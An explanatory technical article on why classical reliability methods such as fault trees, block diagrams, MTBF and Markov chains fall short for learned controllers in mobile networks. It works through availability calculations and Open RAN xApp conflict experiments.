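# Why fault trees, block diagrams, MTBF and Markov models fall short for AI-driven control loops

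## What is an AI-driven control loop, and what counts as its failure?

Reliability engineering estimates how often a system will fail and how long it will stay out of service. In its classical methods, an engineer lists the system's components, finds out how often each one breaks, and computes how often the whole system will stop working. These methods have worked well for telephone exchanges, aircraft and power stations for more than half a century. Mobile operators are now adding software that has learned from data how to run part of the network and that carries out its decisions without a person approving them. The classical methods suit this software less well, because it can switch off a radio cell that people need even when all its servers are up and its program has no bugs.

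### Measuring, deciding, acting

A control loop is a cycle in which a controller measures a system, acts on it, and then measures the result. A room thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating up or down. Its next reading includes the effect of that adjustment. Control engineers call the difference between the desired value and the measured one the error, and the strength of the controller's reaction to it the gain.

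Delay matters as much as gain, and the two interact. Suppose a unit can both heat and cool, and once per step it corrects the temperature by K times the error, K being the gain. With fresh readings, the error at the next step is

e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t).

With K = 1.2, a room that has long been 10 degrees too cold is 2 degrees too warm after one step and 0.4 too cold after two, and then it settles. Now let each reading arrive one step late, so that the unit corrects for the previous error:

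e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t−1).

The same room starts 10 degrees too cold, then becomes 2 too warm, 14 too warm, 11.6 too warm, 5.2 too cold and 19.1 too cold, and the swings keep growing. The delay has halved the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, from 2 to 1. The sensor, wiring and heater meet their specifications throughout.

In a mobile network, a controller might save energy by measuring the traffic on each radio cell at quiet hours and switching off the cells that are not needed. Phones in the area then move to neighbouring cells, and the next measurements include the higher load there. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) describes a loop of this sort at China Mobile, in which the management system predicts traffic and adjusts the switch-off thresholds using cell data sampled every 15 minutes. A crowd that gathers just after a sample can go undetected for almost 15 minutes.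 Another loop in the same trial gave priority to chosen users' video, and its feedback ran through the phones. Once the connection steadied, video apps switched to higher picture quality and traffic grew by 3 to 6%, so the controller was itself causing part of the network's load.

None of this requires AI. The room with the late thermostat involved no learning. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the European standards body ETSI, lists the closed loop among the ideas that do not depend on AI. Belter and Głąbowski note in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) that early network automation could run complex procedures, but people had designed all the reasoning in them.

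### What a learned controller is

A learned controller chooses actions using a rule that came from training rather than one a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, training supplies the whole rule. The controller tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards actions that scored well. *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh, 2026) lists uses in radio networks, such as tuning the handover of phones between cells, and adds that reinforcement learning typically gives only limited guarantees of safety or reliability.

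Often training supplies only a part. China Mobile's service controller chooses for each user u the action

â = arg max E[ U( q̂(a, x) ) ], taken over all permitted actions a.

Here x is the network's data about the user (the application, radio conditions and movement), q̂ is a trained model's prediction of the speed, delay and quality that action a would bring, and U is the operator's function for scoring them. Ordinary code then searches for the action with the best score. If the model predicts a delay of 20 milliseconds for one setting and 30 for another, but the actual delays are reversed, the code runs as written, picks the worse setting and raises no alarm.

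Wrong predictions have two common causes. One is that live conditions differ from the training data. Li and colleagues say that 5G relies mostly on models trained offline, whose performance may deteriorate when that happens. The other is that a model makes some mistakes even on familiar data. The trial's traffic classifier recognised more than 1,000 types of application with an accuracy above 95%, and it served 4,800 users at once. At exactly 95%, with mistakes spread evenly, it would mislabel the traffic of about 240 of those users at any moment, even with no bug in the code. Many models also give no indication of how uncertain their predictions are. SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, from the European Union's 6G research programme, calls deterministic models unsuited to autonomous decisions under uncertainty because they cannot provide a level of confidence for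 their predictions.

Most learned controllers in 5G are frozen, meaning that engineers train them once and fix their parameters before putting them into service. The network may drift away from the conditions a controller learned, but the version the engineers tested keeps running until somebody installs a new one. Online adaptation changes the parameters while the controller is in service. This lets the controller follow the drift, but makes it harder to vouch for, because the parameters tested on Monday may have changed by Friday. Li and colleagues consider online training with a validation step the most promising answer to the mismatch between training data and live data, and propose it as a direction for 6G.

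### Where the loops sit in a mobile network

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and their antennas. It connects phones to the core network, which checks each phone's identity, sets up its connections and passes its traffic to the internet. Management systems configure both networks and monitor them for faults. Base stations traditionally came with their vendor's closed control software. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that mobile operators founded in 2018, publishes specifications for a more open design called Open RAN. This design moves part of the control into two separate controllers.

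The non-real-time controller belongs to the management side, where it sets longer-term policies, manages the training and distribution of models, and hosts applications called rApps. Rakuten Symphony, the software sister of the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, puts rApp loops at a second or longer. *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (RCR Wireless News, 2025) gives minutes to hours as the typical interval in practice. The near-real-time controller sits closer to the base stations and hosts control applications called xApps. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that their loops run at 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Faster loops stay inside the base station, such as the one in the scheduler that decides which phone gets the next slice of radio time. The slower loops shape the conditions under which the faster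 ones work, so the layers are not independent.

xApps also share information. The near-real-time controller has a common database, the Shared Data Layer, where xApps and the platform itself can read and write facts about cells, phones and recent measurements. An xApp may therefore act on a number that another xApp stored there, quite apart from the case in which two of them adjust the same setting and conflict.

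The core network has its own source of predictions, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which the standards body 3GPP defined for 5G. It collects data from other core functions and the management systems and returns statistics or forecasts, such as the expected load on a function or a warning that a device is behaving oddly. Other functions subscribe to this output and act on it, because the NWDAF does not steer traffic itself. Each loop therefore runs through at least two pieces of software, and a single forecast can feed several loops.

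### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes. A fault is a defect in a part that can cause the system to fail. An error is a wrong state inside the system, which differs from what control engineers mean by the word. A failure happens when the service the system delivers departs from what is required. A cracked joint in a thermostat's sensor is a fault, the reading of 15 degrees in a room at 20 is an error, and the overheated room is the failure. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can disappear before anyone outside the system notices.

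The terms "error" and "failure" apply fairly easily to learned controllers. Suppose a model trained on ordinary weekdays predicts an empty evening beside a stadium on the night of a concert, so the cell there switches off and calls drop. The wrong prediction is an error, and the dropped calls are a failure. The fault is harder to identify. One engineer might blame the training data, and another the decision to rely on the model that night. Neither is a part with a failure rate per million hours, which a classical reliability calculation needs as input.

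The required service must also be defined. Trials tend to evaluate learned controllers by averages. At China Mobile, for example, mean radio-link delay for short videos fell from 43.0 to 32.0 milliseconds. But an average can improve while service gets worse for some users. Nobody can count failures until the operator specifies a limit, whom it applies to, and how long a breach must last to qualify.

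Reliability is the probability that a system delivers its required service without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Availability is the share of time during which it delivers the service. The telecom industry's customary "five nines" availability, 99.999%, allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. A system with one outage of that length has the same availability as a system with about 316 one-second interruptions, but their reliability is very different.

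Safety, the absence of unacceptable harm to people and surroundings, is also a separate property. A heater that shuts down at every doubtful reading is safe but often unavailable. Designers of learned controllers face a similar trade-off when they add runtime assurance, a check that hands control to a simpler fallback if the learned controller's actions look unsafe.

### How far operators had gone by late 2026

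Learned controllers were in commercial service by then, and the best-documented case is a slow loop. Rakuten Mobile runs machine-learning rApps across Japan that predict the behaviour of radio sites and switch equipment off to save energy. "In this case, a human doesn't take any action," its chief data and AI officer, Sachin Verma, says in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), which reports that the system cut power bills by 17 to 20%. Rakuten Symphony (2026) announced in February that applications for the controller were running nationwide, and the ones it describes are rApps on the non-real-time controller. Neither source reports how many cells were switched off wrongly.

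The industry association TM Forum rated the energy loop at level 4 on its 0-to-5 scale of network autonomy, which means the network analyses and decides without human intervention. The grade describes who decides and doesn't give a failure rate. In July Verma still counted automated repair among the unfinished work. By the end of October Rakuten had a level 3.95 certificate for an AI loop that handles faults in its IP network from detection to recovery without staff, according to a Japanese news report, ケータイ Watch's *楽天モバイルと楽天シンフォニー、AI障害管理で「自律型ネットワーク レベル3.95」認定を取得* (2026).

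In the United States, AT&T has had another company's rApp in its live network since July 2025, while Converge Digest describes the Ericsson automation platform that includes the radio controller as still being deployed. Verizon and Ericsson are rolling out radio automation nationwide, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*. Such platforms run hand-written policy rules as well as AI, so an rApp in production is weak evidence of a learned controller.

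Inside the base station, operators had mostly got as far as trials. The most popular candidate was link adaptation, which sets how densely data is packed onto the radio signal as conditions change. T-Mobile US tried an Ericsson scheduler with learned link adaptation on customer traffic, and PhoneArena's *T-Mobile 5G about to leap ahead of AT&T and Verizon again* reports gains of nearly 10% in spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of radio spectrum) and 15% in download speed. A trial on SoftBank's commercial network reached gains of up to about 25% in spectral efficiency and 50% in download speed, but ABI Research's *AI Moves into Commercial RAN* puts the average over all locations at roughly 10% for both. Optus in Australia also reported gains on its live network, according to *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026). In the same article, SK Telecom cautions that extending such features across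 several vendors' equipment remains difficult. AT&T (2026) describes its own March 2026 result as a demonstration.

China Mobile's trial was much larger, with 5,000 base stations in 31 cities during 2024. Its two learned energy-saving schemes cut consumption by 26.6% and 34.16% compared with a network with no energy saving. Conventional rules would have saved about 21%, so learning added roughly 5 and 13 percentage points. The next phase of the plan was to extend the schemes to 475,000 base stations. *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Orange was preparing in September 2026 to test Nokia's AI radio platform in its live network. Nokia planned the platform for 2027.

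Less has been documented about learned xApps. Rakuten used some in an energy-saving trial, and Obiuwevwi and colleagues, who built a classifier of network states into an xApp, remark that few studies had measured AI running inside the near-real-time loop on a live testbed. Open RAN, the architecture that hosts xApps, is also far from universal. *Open Network Index* (Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel, 2026), a survey of 50 large operators in partnership with Dell, found that 34% had deployed some form of Open RAN and 8% a multi-vendor form. In Brown's *Open RAN Operator Survey* (2026), which suppliers sponsored, 10% of respondents said their companies were running trials or pilots of AI agents for radio automation, and another 48% said theirs were evaluating them.

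## What do fault trees, block diagrams, MTBF and Markov chains calculate?

The classical methods start from the ordinary failures and repairs of servers and programs, which occur in a mobile network with or without learned controllers. One small example can illustrate all the methods. Suppose every data session passes through three network functions, A, B and C, in sequence. The operator runs two copies of each function, and either copy can carry the traffic alone. A copy works for 999 hours on average before it fails, and a repair takes one hour on average.

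### Failure rate, MTBF and repair time

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next, which is 999 hours for each copy. Usage varies. Di Mauro, Cerroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Availability in Virtualized Networks*, a survey of reliability models, call this quantity the mean time to failure, and some engineers include the repair in the MTBF. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is one hour. A copy's long-run availability is then

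A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR) = 999 / (999 + 1) = 0.999.

The copy is therefore unavailable for 0.001 of the time, or almost 9 hours a year. The calculation uses only the two averages, so it holds whether the failures arrive evenly or bunch together.

To calculate reliability, an engineer also needs the failure rate λ. This is the chance per hour that a part which is still working will fail. If the rate is constant, then λ = 1/MTBF, and the reliability over t hours is

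R(t) = e^(−λt) = e^(−t/MTBF).

A copy has a 97.6% chance of getting through a day but only a 37% chance of reaching the average of 999 hours, because a minority that run for much longer pull the average up.

If the failure rate is constant, a part that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that started this morning. The failure rate of real parts often follows a "bathtub" curve instead, starting high, then staying low and level, then rising with age. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls a constant rate the standard assumption, but it requires that nothing wears out and that trial running before assembly has removed every early failure. In the handbook's plot of the Space Shuttle's ascent, the main engines have a constant failure rate, but the solid rocket boosters follow the bathtub curve. Di Mauro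 and colleagues apply the curve to software too, listing configuration mistakes among the causes of early failures and neglected updates among the causes of late ones.

Ideally, the rates come from records of the same part in the same use. The NASA handbook ranks the alternatives, with standard reliability tables last. The records are often sparse. In the handbook's sample of Space Shuttle data, a safety disk made to burst under pressure has no recorded failures. The analysts still estimated its mean leakage rate at 0.0000255 per hour, with a 90% range from about 0.0000004 to 0.0001, a 225-fold difference.

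The one-hour repair in the example also assumes that somebody notices the failure at once. An idle spare can fail without anyone noticing, and it then stays broken for an average of half the interval between tests. If an idle spare failed as often as a running copy and engineers tested it once a week, it would be unavailable about 8% of the time instead of 0.1%, according to the handbook's formula for standby parts.

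### Block diagrams

A reliability block diagram shows which parts a system needs. An engineer draws parts in series if the system needs all of them, and in parallel if any one is enough. If the parts fail and recover independently, their availabilities combine as follows:

series: A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

parallel: A = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aₙ).

Independence means that one part is no more or less likely to be down when another is down. In the example, both copies of a function are therefore down for 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the time. The chain needs all three pairs, so its availability is 0.999999³, or about 0.999997, which amounts to about 1.6 minutes of downtime a year. With a single copy of each function, the chain would be down for about 26 hours a year. Duplication cuts the downtime by a factor of about a thousand, but this result depends on multiplying 0.001 by 0.001,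 which is valid only if the two copies are independent.

Some functions need several copies at once to carry their load. If one of them needs two copies out of three, its availability is the chance that exactly two work plus the chance that all three do:

A = 3a²(1 − a) + a³, where a = 0.999 is the availability of one copy.

The unavailability is about 0.000003, three times that of a pair in which either copy is enough, despite the extra copy.

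The yearly figure of 1.6 minutes is an average over many years with no downtime and an occasional year with about half an hour. Each copy fails about once per 1,000 hours, and its partner is down for 0.001 of the time, so a pair loses its last working copy 2 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000002 times per hour. Three pairs therefore have one outage in about 167,000 hours, or 19 years. Dividing the unavailability by this frequency gives an average outage length of half an hour.

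### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 for a study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. An engineer starts from the failure of interest, the top event, and works back to the part failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. In the example the top event is "the chain carries no traffic":

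top event = (A1 and A2) or (B1 and B2) or (C1 and C2),

where A1 stands for "copy 1 of function A is down", and so on.

This expression contains the system's structure function, the fixed rule that determines whether the system works for each combination of working and failed parts. Six copies with two states each allow 64 combinations. A pair works in three of its four combinations, so the chain of three pairs works in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 64. The block diagram represents the same rule, and an engineer can convert it into the fault tree or the fault tree into it.

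A cut set is a combination of part failures that causes the top event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a formal language for querying fault trees, defines a minimal cut set as one that contains no smaller cut set. The chain's minimal cut sets are {A1, A2}, {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}. The paper also defines minimal path sets, the smallest groups of parts that keep the system running as long as they work. The chain has eight, each containing one copy from every function. Finding either kind of set requires no failure data. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), another survey, calls the search for cut sets qualitative analysis and the calculation of probabilities from them quantitative analysis.

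For the quantitative part, the engineer multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results:

P(top event) ≈ P(A1)P(A2) + P(B1)P(B2) + P(C1)P(C2) = 3 × 0.000001 = 0.000003.

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the times when two pairs are down together. Here that adds only about three parts in a trillion. Stamatelatos and colleagues say such sums are accurate to within about 10% as long as the part probabilities are below 0.1. They also describe a method based on binary decision diagrams that gives the exact value.

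Cut sets also make weak points quick to find. Suppose all six copies share a power supply that is down for 0.00001 of the time, a hundredth as much as any single copy. The power supply forms a minimal cut set by itself, so the chain's unavailability rises to 0.000013, about 7 minutes a year, and the power supply accounts for 77% of it. Stamatelatos and colleagues report similar concentration in many past analyses, where fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

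The rule for an AND gate without the assumption of independence is

P(A1 and A2) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1),

where the last term is the probability that copy 2 is down given that copy 1 is. If the copies are independent, that term is 0.001. If copy 2 always goes down with copy 1, the term is 1, and the pair is no better than a single copy. Reality usually lies somewhere between. Analysts can then add the common cause to the tree as an event of its own, often with a fixed share of the copies' failure rate, known as the beta factor.

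### Markov chains

A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) is a model that jumps between listed states at rates that depend only on the present state. A single copy has two states, up and down. It jumps down at the failure rate λ = 1/999 per hour and up again at the repair rate μ = 1/MTTR = 1 per hour. In the long run there must be as many jumps down as up, which gives the balance equation and, with the rule that probabilities add up to one, the solution:

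λ·p(up) = μ·p(down), p(up) + p(down) = 1,

p(up) = μ / (λ + μ) = 0.999.

This is the MTBF formula again. A CTMC of the whole example would have 64 states, or 27 if the engineer merges states that differ only in which of two identical copies is down. If the copies are independent, solving the chain gives 0.000003, the same as multiplication, but takes considerably more work.

The extra work pays off once the parts affect each other. Suppose each pair has only one repair crew, so a second broken copy must wait until the first is back. Three states are enough, named by the number of working copies:

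| Jump | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 2λ (either copy can fail) |
| 1 → 0 | λ |
| 1 → 2 | μ |
| 0 → 1 | μ (one crew, one repair at a time) |

The balance equations are

2λ·p₂ = μ·p₁, λ·p₁ = μ·p₀, p₂ + p₁ + p₀ = 1.

The first two equations give p₁ = 2(λ/μ)·p₂ and p₀ = 2(λ/μ)²·p₂. With the example's numbers, p₂ = 0.998, p₁ = 0.001998 and p₀ = 0.000002. The pair is now down for twice as much total time as the block diagram predicts. With a repair crew for each copy, the last rate in the table would be 2μ and p₀ would fall back to 0.000001.

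Having one repair crew instead of two barely changes the number of outages, but it doubles their average length from half an hour to an hour. Two crews can repair both failed units at once, and the outage ends when the first repair finishes. If every pair in the chain has one crew, the chain's unavailability is 0.000006, or 3.2 minutes a year. A simple block diagram is the same for one crew and for two, so it gives 1.6 minutes a year in both cases.

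Omitting the factor of 2 in the first row of the table would halve the calculated unavailability and hide the increase caused by having a single crew. Di Mauro and colleagues describe a similar three-state chain for two virtual machines, but their text gives both failure jumps the rate λ, which would have this effect if both machines are running.

When failed parts can be repaired, only the CTMC gives a redundant pair's exact reliability, which is the probability that it runs for a given period, such as a year, without an outage. According to product documentation from the software company PTC, which works through the case with two simultaneous repairs, methods that combine part probabilities can give the pair's availability but not its exact reliability. Reliability depends on whether each repair finishes before the other copy fails, and the part probabilities don't include the order of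 those events.

A Markov chain's states can describe the system's environment as well as its components. *Availability and Reliability Analysis of a Two-Unit Parallel System Subject to Failure* (Thilaka, Hemanth Kumar and Udayabaskaran, 2025) models two units with one repair facility in an environment that has N levels, each with its own failure rate. A network engineer could use these levels to represent quiet and busy hours. However, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Three independent subsystems with 1,000 states each are easy to solve one at a time, but a joint model would have a billion states.

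### How engineers apply the methods to virtualised 5G networks

In a virtualised network, the network functions are programs on general-purpose servers. A hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer, and the programs often run inside these virtual machines in lighter packages called containers. This makes the programs easy to copy, but each layer depends on the one below it, so a failed server takes down every virtual machine on it and every container inside those.

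Di Mauro and colleagues sorted 142 studies of such networks and related cloud systems by method. Only 18 use block diagrams or fault trees alone, while 99 use a single state-based model and 25 combine methods. More than half of the 99 use Petri nets, a compact notation in which tokens move between places such as "working" and "failed". Software can generate the Markov chain from the Petri net. Some versions allow instantaneous moves, which suit the stacked parts because when a server's token moves to "failed", the tokens of the containers above it can move there at once.

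One combined model in the survey covers the system that sets up voice and video calls in a mobile network. At the top, a block diagram puts four network functions in series. Below it, a fault tree for each function joins the processor, storage, application, operating system and hypervisor with OR gates. At the bottom, each of these parts has a CTMC. The one for an application has four states: working, failed but unnoticed, failed and noticed, and awaiting a second repair because the automatic recovery did not work. Let δ be the rate at which the system notices a failure, μ₁ the rate of automatic recovery, k the chance that recovery fails, and μ₂ the rate of the second repair. The average downtime per failure is then

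1/δ + 1/μ₁ + k/μ₂.

Suppose that noticing takes one minute and recovery two minutes, and that one recovery in ten fails and requires a second repair lasting an hour. The average is 1 + 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 minutes. A single figure for repair time would not show that two-thirds of this average comes from the second repairs.

Another model in the survey has three states for a 5G base station: every setting at its best value, one or more settings wrong, and out of service. A learned controller could put a base station in a state like the second one. A Markov chain can therefore represent bad settings if somebody supplies the rate at which they arise. In their list of open problems, Di Mauro and colleagues treat machine learning mainly as an aid to predicting failures and automating recovery. They separately warn that increasingly complex automated management with less human control could harm availability.

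In *Optimizing 5G Network Availability*, Temericht, Decocq and colleagues (2025) compared block diagrams with Markov chains on a path through six 5G functions. The path had two units that share a base station's processing at each end and two functions that forward data in the core network between them. Every function consisted of two small programs, each in its own virtual machine on its own server. Without spares, the failure of any machine stopped the path, and both methods gave an availability of 98.999%, or more than 87 hours of downtime a year. When the researchers added copies of every program and every function, both methods put availability above 99.99999%. For this design, the Markov calculation took 211 seconds and the block diagram took 8. The researchers recommend block diagrams for large systems.

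The speed advantage is real, but the comparison was unlikely to produce different results for the two methods. For the design without spares, the researchers used the Markov chain to model one function, then raised that function's availability to the sixth power, assuming that the functions were independent. The block diagram does the same. A shared repair crew would have made the functions dependent, and the two methods' results would then have differed.

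Agreement between the methods also doesn't reveal mistakes they share. The study lists a server failure rate of 0.0002 per hour and a repair rate of 1 per hour, which give an availability of 0.9998, but its calculation uses 0.999175. With the listed rates, the path without spares would be down for about 22 hours a year, a quarter of the published figure. The figure for one of the designs with spares also looks wrong. When neither outer unit is duplicated, the path is unavailable 0.015% of the time, so duplicating one of them should roughly halve that. The published figure is roughly 0.0002%, and both methods again agree on it.

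The study also models each program as going down only when its virtual machine does. This is a reasonable simplification for crashes that end with a restart, but a program that keeps running and makes bad decisions would count as available throughout.

### Five assumptions

The calculations above rest on five assumptions, though no single method needs all of them in their strict form:

1. The engineer has a complete list of the parts, and each part has a few known states.
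2. A fixed, loop-free structure function determines from the states of the parts whether the system works.
3. The parts fail and recover independently, or the engineer has specified how they depend on each other.
4. Failure and repair rates are stable enough for engineers to estimate them from data.
5. The system's future depends only on its present state, and that state is on the list.

The first assumption comes from how engineers define a system. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US nuclear regulator's manual, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) describe a system as a deterministic entity made up of interacting discrete elements. To calculate a failure probability, they advise dividing the system only as far as component failures for which data are obtainable, which ties the list of parts to assumption 4. They also insist that a changed design is a new system and needs a new analysis, which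 is assumption 2 in practice. Di Mauro and colleagues say existing formal methods are less effective for cascading failures in cloud-based networks because they often assume static configurations. "Loop-free" means that no event in the tree may be among its own causes, so engineers have to cut any such loop before calculating.

The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | 1. Parts and states | 2. Structure function | 3. Dependence | 4. Rates | 5. Present state only |
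|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTBF formula | One part, up or down | Not needed | Not needed | Stable averages | Only for R(t) = e^(−λt) |
| Block diagram | Each part up or down | Needed | Simple formulas need independence | A probability for each part | Not needed |
| Fault tree | Each part up or down | Needed | Independent, or specified in the tree; cut sets need neither | A probability for each basic event; cut sets need none | Not needed |
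| CTMC | Every state of the system | Each state marked up or down; jumps may form loops | Written into the rates | A constant rate for each jump | Needed |

Engineers have standard extensions for cases in which an assumption is too strict. Dynamic fault trees add gates for the order of events. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a main unit, a spare and a switch that brings in the spare. The system fails if the switch breaks before the main unit does, because the spare can't be brought in, but it keeps working if the switch breaks afterwards, because the spare is already running. With constant failure rates λₛ for the switch and λₚ for the main unit, the switch breaks first with probability λₛ/(λₛ + λₚ), which is 1 in 11 if its rate is a tenth of the main unit's. An ordinary AND gate ignores this order. Software solves the dynamic tree by converting it into a Markov chain, so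 the method also relies on assumption 5 and has the same growth in the number of states.

Semi-Markov models relax the fifth assumption. In a CTMC, the chance that a repair finishes in the next minute does not depend on how long the repair has already taken. A semi-Markov model allows any distribution for the time spent in a state. Di Mauro and colleagues describe one for a hypervisor that becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

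The shape of the repair-time distribution can matter as much as its average. If every repair in the example took exactly one hour, a second copy that failed during the first copy's repair would do so halfway through, on average. The outage would average half an hour even with a single crew, and the doubling found above would almost disappear. An exact calculation must include how long the first repair has been running when the second copy fails. This requires a Markov regenerative process, a more general model in which the future has to depend only on the current state at certain moments, rather than at all times.

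Reward models keep the Markov chain but attach a number to each state, such as the capacity it provides or the cost it causes. This relaxes the division into up and down. Take a pair with two repair crews, and suppose that one working copy can carry only half of the full load. The pair has some capacity for 99.9999% of the time, but its average capacity is

1 × 0.998001 + 0.5 × 0.001998 + 0 × 0.000001 = 0.999,

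exactly that of a single full-size copy. Whether the second copy improves the service or merely softens its failures depends on how much capacity the users need, and the engineer has to decide that before choosing the numbers.

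## Can a network fail while every part of it works?

If the first two of the five assumptions hold (a complete list of parts and a fixed structure function), a system must work whenever all its parts work. In Open RAN, an operator can buy xApps from several vendors, each of which tested its product alone, and run them on one controller. Two xApps that work as designed can then send contradictory commands to the same radio cell.

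Such conflicts are older than Open RAN. In *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) survey 106 papers and trace the conflicts to the self-organising functions of 4G networks, which overwrote each other's settings. They expect the conflicts to get worse as learned functions replace fixed rules.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter to different values. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) gives the example of transmit power. One xApp raises it so that phones at the edge of the cell keep their connection, and another lowers it to reduce interference with neighbouring cells.

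In an indirect conflict, the xApps set different parameters that affect the same measure of service. One might even out the load by changing the signal offset that determines when phones move to the next cell, while another tilts the antenna to gain capacity. Both changes shift the effective edge of the cell.

In an implicit conflict, the connection between the xApps is hidden until they run together. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a load-balancing xApp that moves phones out of a crowded cell while an energy-saving xApp lowers the power of the neighbouring cells. The phones arrive in cells with a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

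Published definitions of indirect and implicit conflicts differ. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an indirect conflict in which one application switches off a radio whose power another is adjusting. The same conflict would be implicit under the definition in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which applies that term when one xApp's setting changes another's. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) calls a conflict implicit if its effect is missing from the operator's table of which settings affect which measures, so a conflict stops being implicit as soon as somebody adds it to the table. Two operators could therefore file the same incident under different types,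 and nobody could pool their records to estimate a rate for each type.

### Two healthy xApps and three phones

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested a direct conflict with real radio transmission. Their testbed near Washington had one base station, three Samsung phones and two slices, which are shares of the network's capacity for different groups of users. Slice A served priority users and slice B everybody else. Every 10 seconds, each of two xApps calculated how many of the base station's P resource blocks (its units of radio capacity) slice A should get:

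xApp 1: P × (r + 1/2) / 2

xApp 2: P / 2,

where r is the share of connected phones that use slice A. The first rule favours slice A when it has more phones, and the second always splits the blocks evenly.

Each run began with one phone in each slice, so r was 1/2 and both rules gave P/2. The network was stable at this stage in all the runs. After a minute a third phone joined slice A, which raised r to 2/3, so xApp 1 requested 7/12 of the blocks while xApp 2 still requested 6/12. In ten runs the controller carried out both xApps' orders as they arrived, and in ten others it rejected xApp 2's orders whenever they conflicted with xApp 1's. The researchers excluded the first minute after the third phone joined, to avoid counting ordinary settling, and then measured download speeds for up to five more minutes.

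| Download throughput, Mbps | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, average of ten runs | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Mean, lowest and highest run | 12.0 to 17.4 | 10.7 to 17.6 |
| Standard deviation over time, average of ten runs | 2.964 | 0.649 |
| Standard deviation, lowest and highest run | 2.181 to 4.875 | 0.109 to 1.509 |

Mitigation reduced the average standard deviation by 78%, and even the least steady run with it was steadier than every run without it. The difference in mean throughput was small compared with the variation between runs. In the least steady run without mitigation, the throughput of the phone in slice B swung between about 10 and 24 Mbps. (The paper's text gives MB/s, but its table of results uses Mbps.) That run had the second-highest mean of the ten without mitigation, so an operator who looked only at averages would have ranked it among the best.

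Both xApps followed hand-written rules, and the researchers built them to conflict, so the test is evidence about automation in general, not about learning. The rules depended on the number of phones, which the xApps' orders did not change, so there was no unstable feedback loop like the thermostat with late readings. Each xApp kept requesting its own fixed value, and the setting alternated between the two. The alternation alone doesn't explain the size of the swings. Slice B's share moved between 6/12 and 5/12, a loss of one sixth, but its phone lost more than half of its throughput. Sultana and colleagues attribute the swings to the conflict but don't explain why throughput fell so much more than the share.

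### How much harm conflicts do

Contradictory settings can also be fairly harmless. In 2026 Brach del Prever and colleagues compared an energy-saving xApp with one that maximises throughput. They used Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radios by cable and simulates the wireless channel between them. These xApps were also rule-based: one removes blocks from a slice in steps of three, and the other adds them. The researchers first ran each xApp alone and compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance was 0.99 for the number of blocks, but only 0.34 for throughput and 0.13 for the queue of waiting data. The device needed just 2 Mbps, so extra blocks were of little use once it had that.

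Demand also mattered in *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study on the same emulator that presents a framework for assessing conflicts before an operator installs the xApps. Five of its xApps picked the number of blocks at random around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds. When one with a low average ran alongside one with a high average, throughput in the slice for fast data fell by about 50% compared with the high-average xApp alone. In the slice for urgent messages, which needs little capacity, the same two xApps had queues that differed by only 0.01 on a similar 0-to-1 scale. The paper's summary figures are a 16% loss of throughput for xApps with similar goals and a degradation of up to 30% for xApps with opposed goals.

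The clearest numbers for learned xApps come from Cinemre and colleagues' simulation of four radio units and 16 users. They used reinforcement learning to train one xApp to set transmit power and another to assign resource blocks, with 100,000 episodes for each. Both xApps had the same goal, to transmit as much data as possible. They did worse in every scenario when run together, by 5% with light traffic and slow users and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast ones. The power xApp sometimes allocated power to blocks that the other xApp had not assigned to any user, and some users received many blocks with too little power to use them well.

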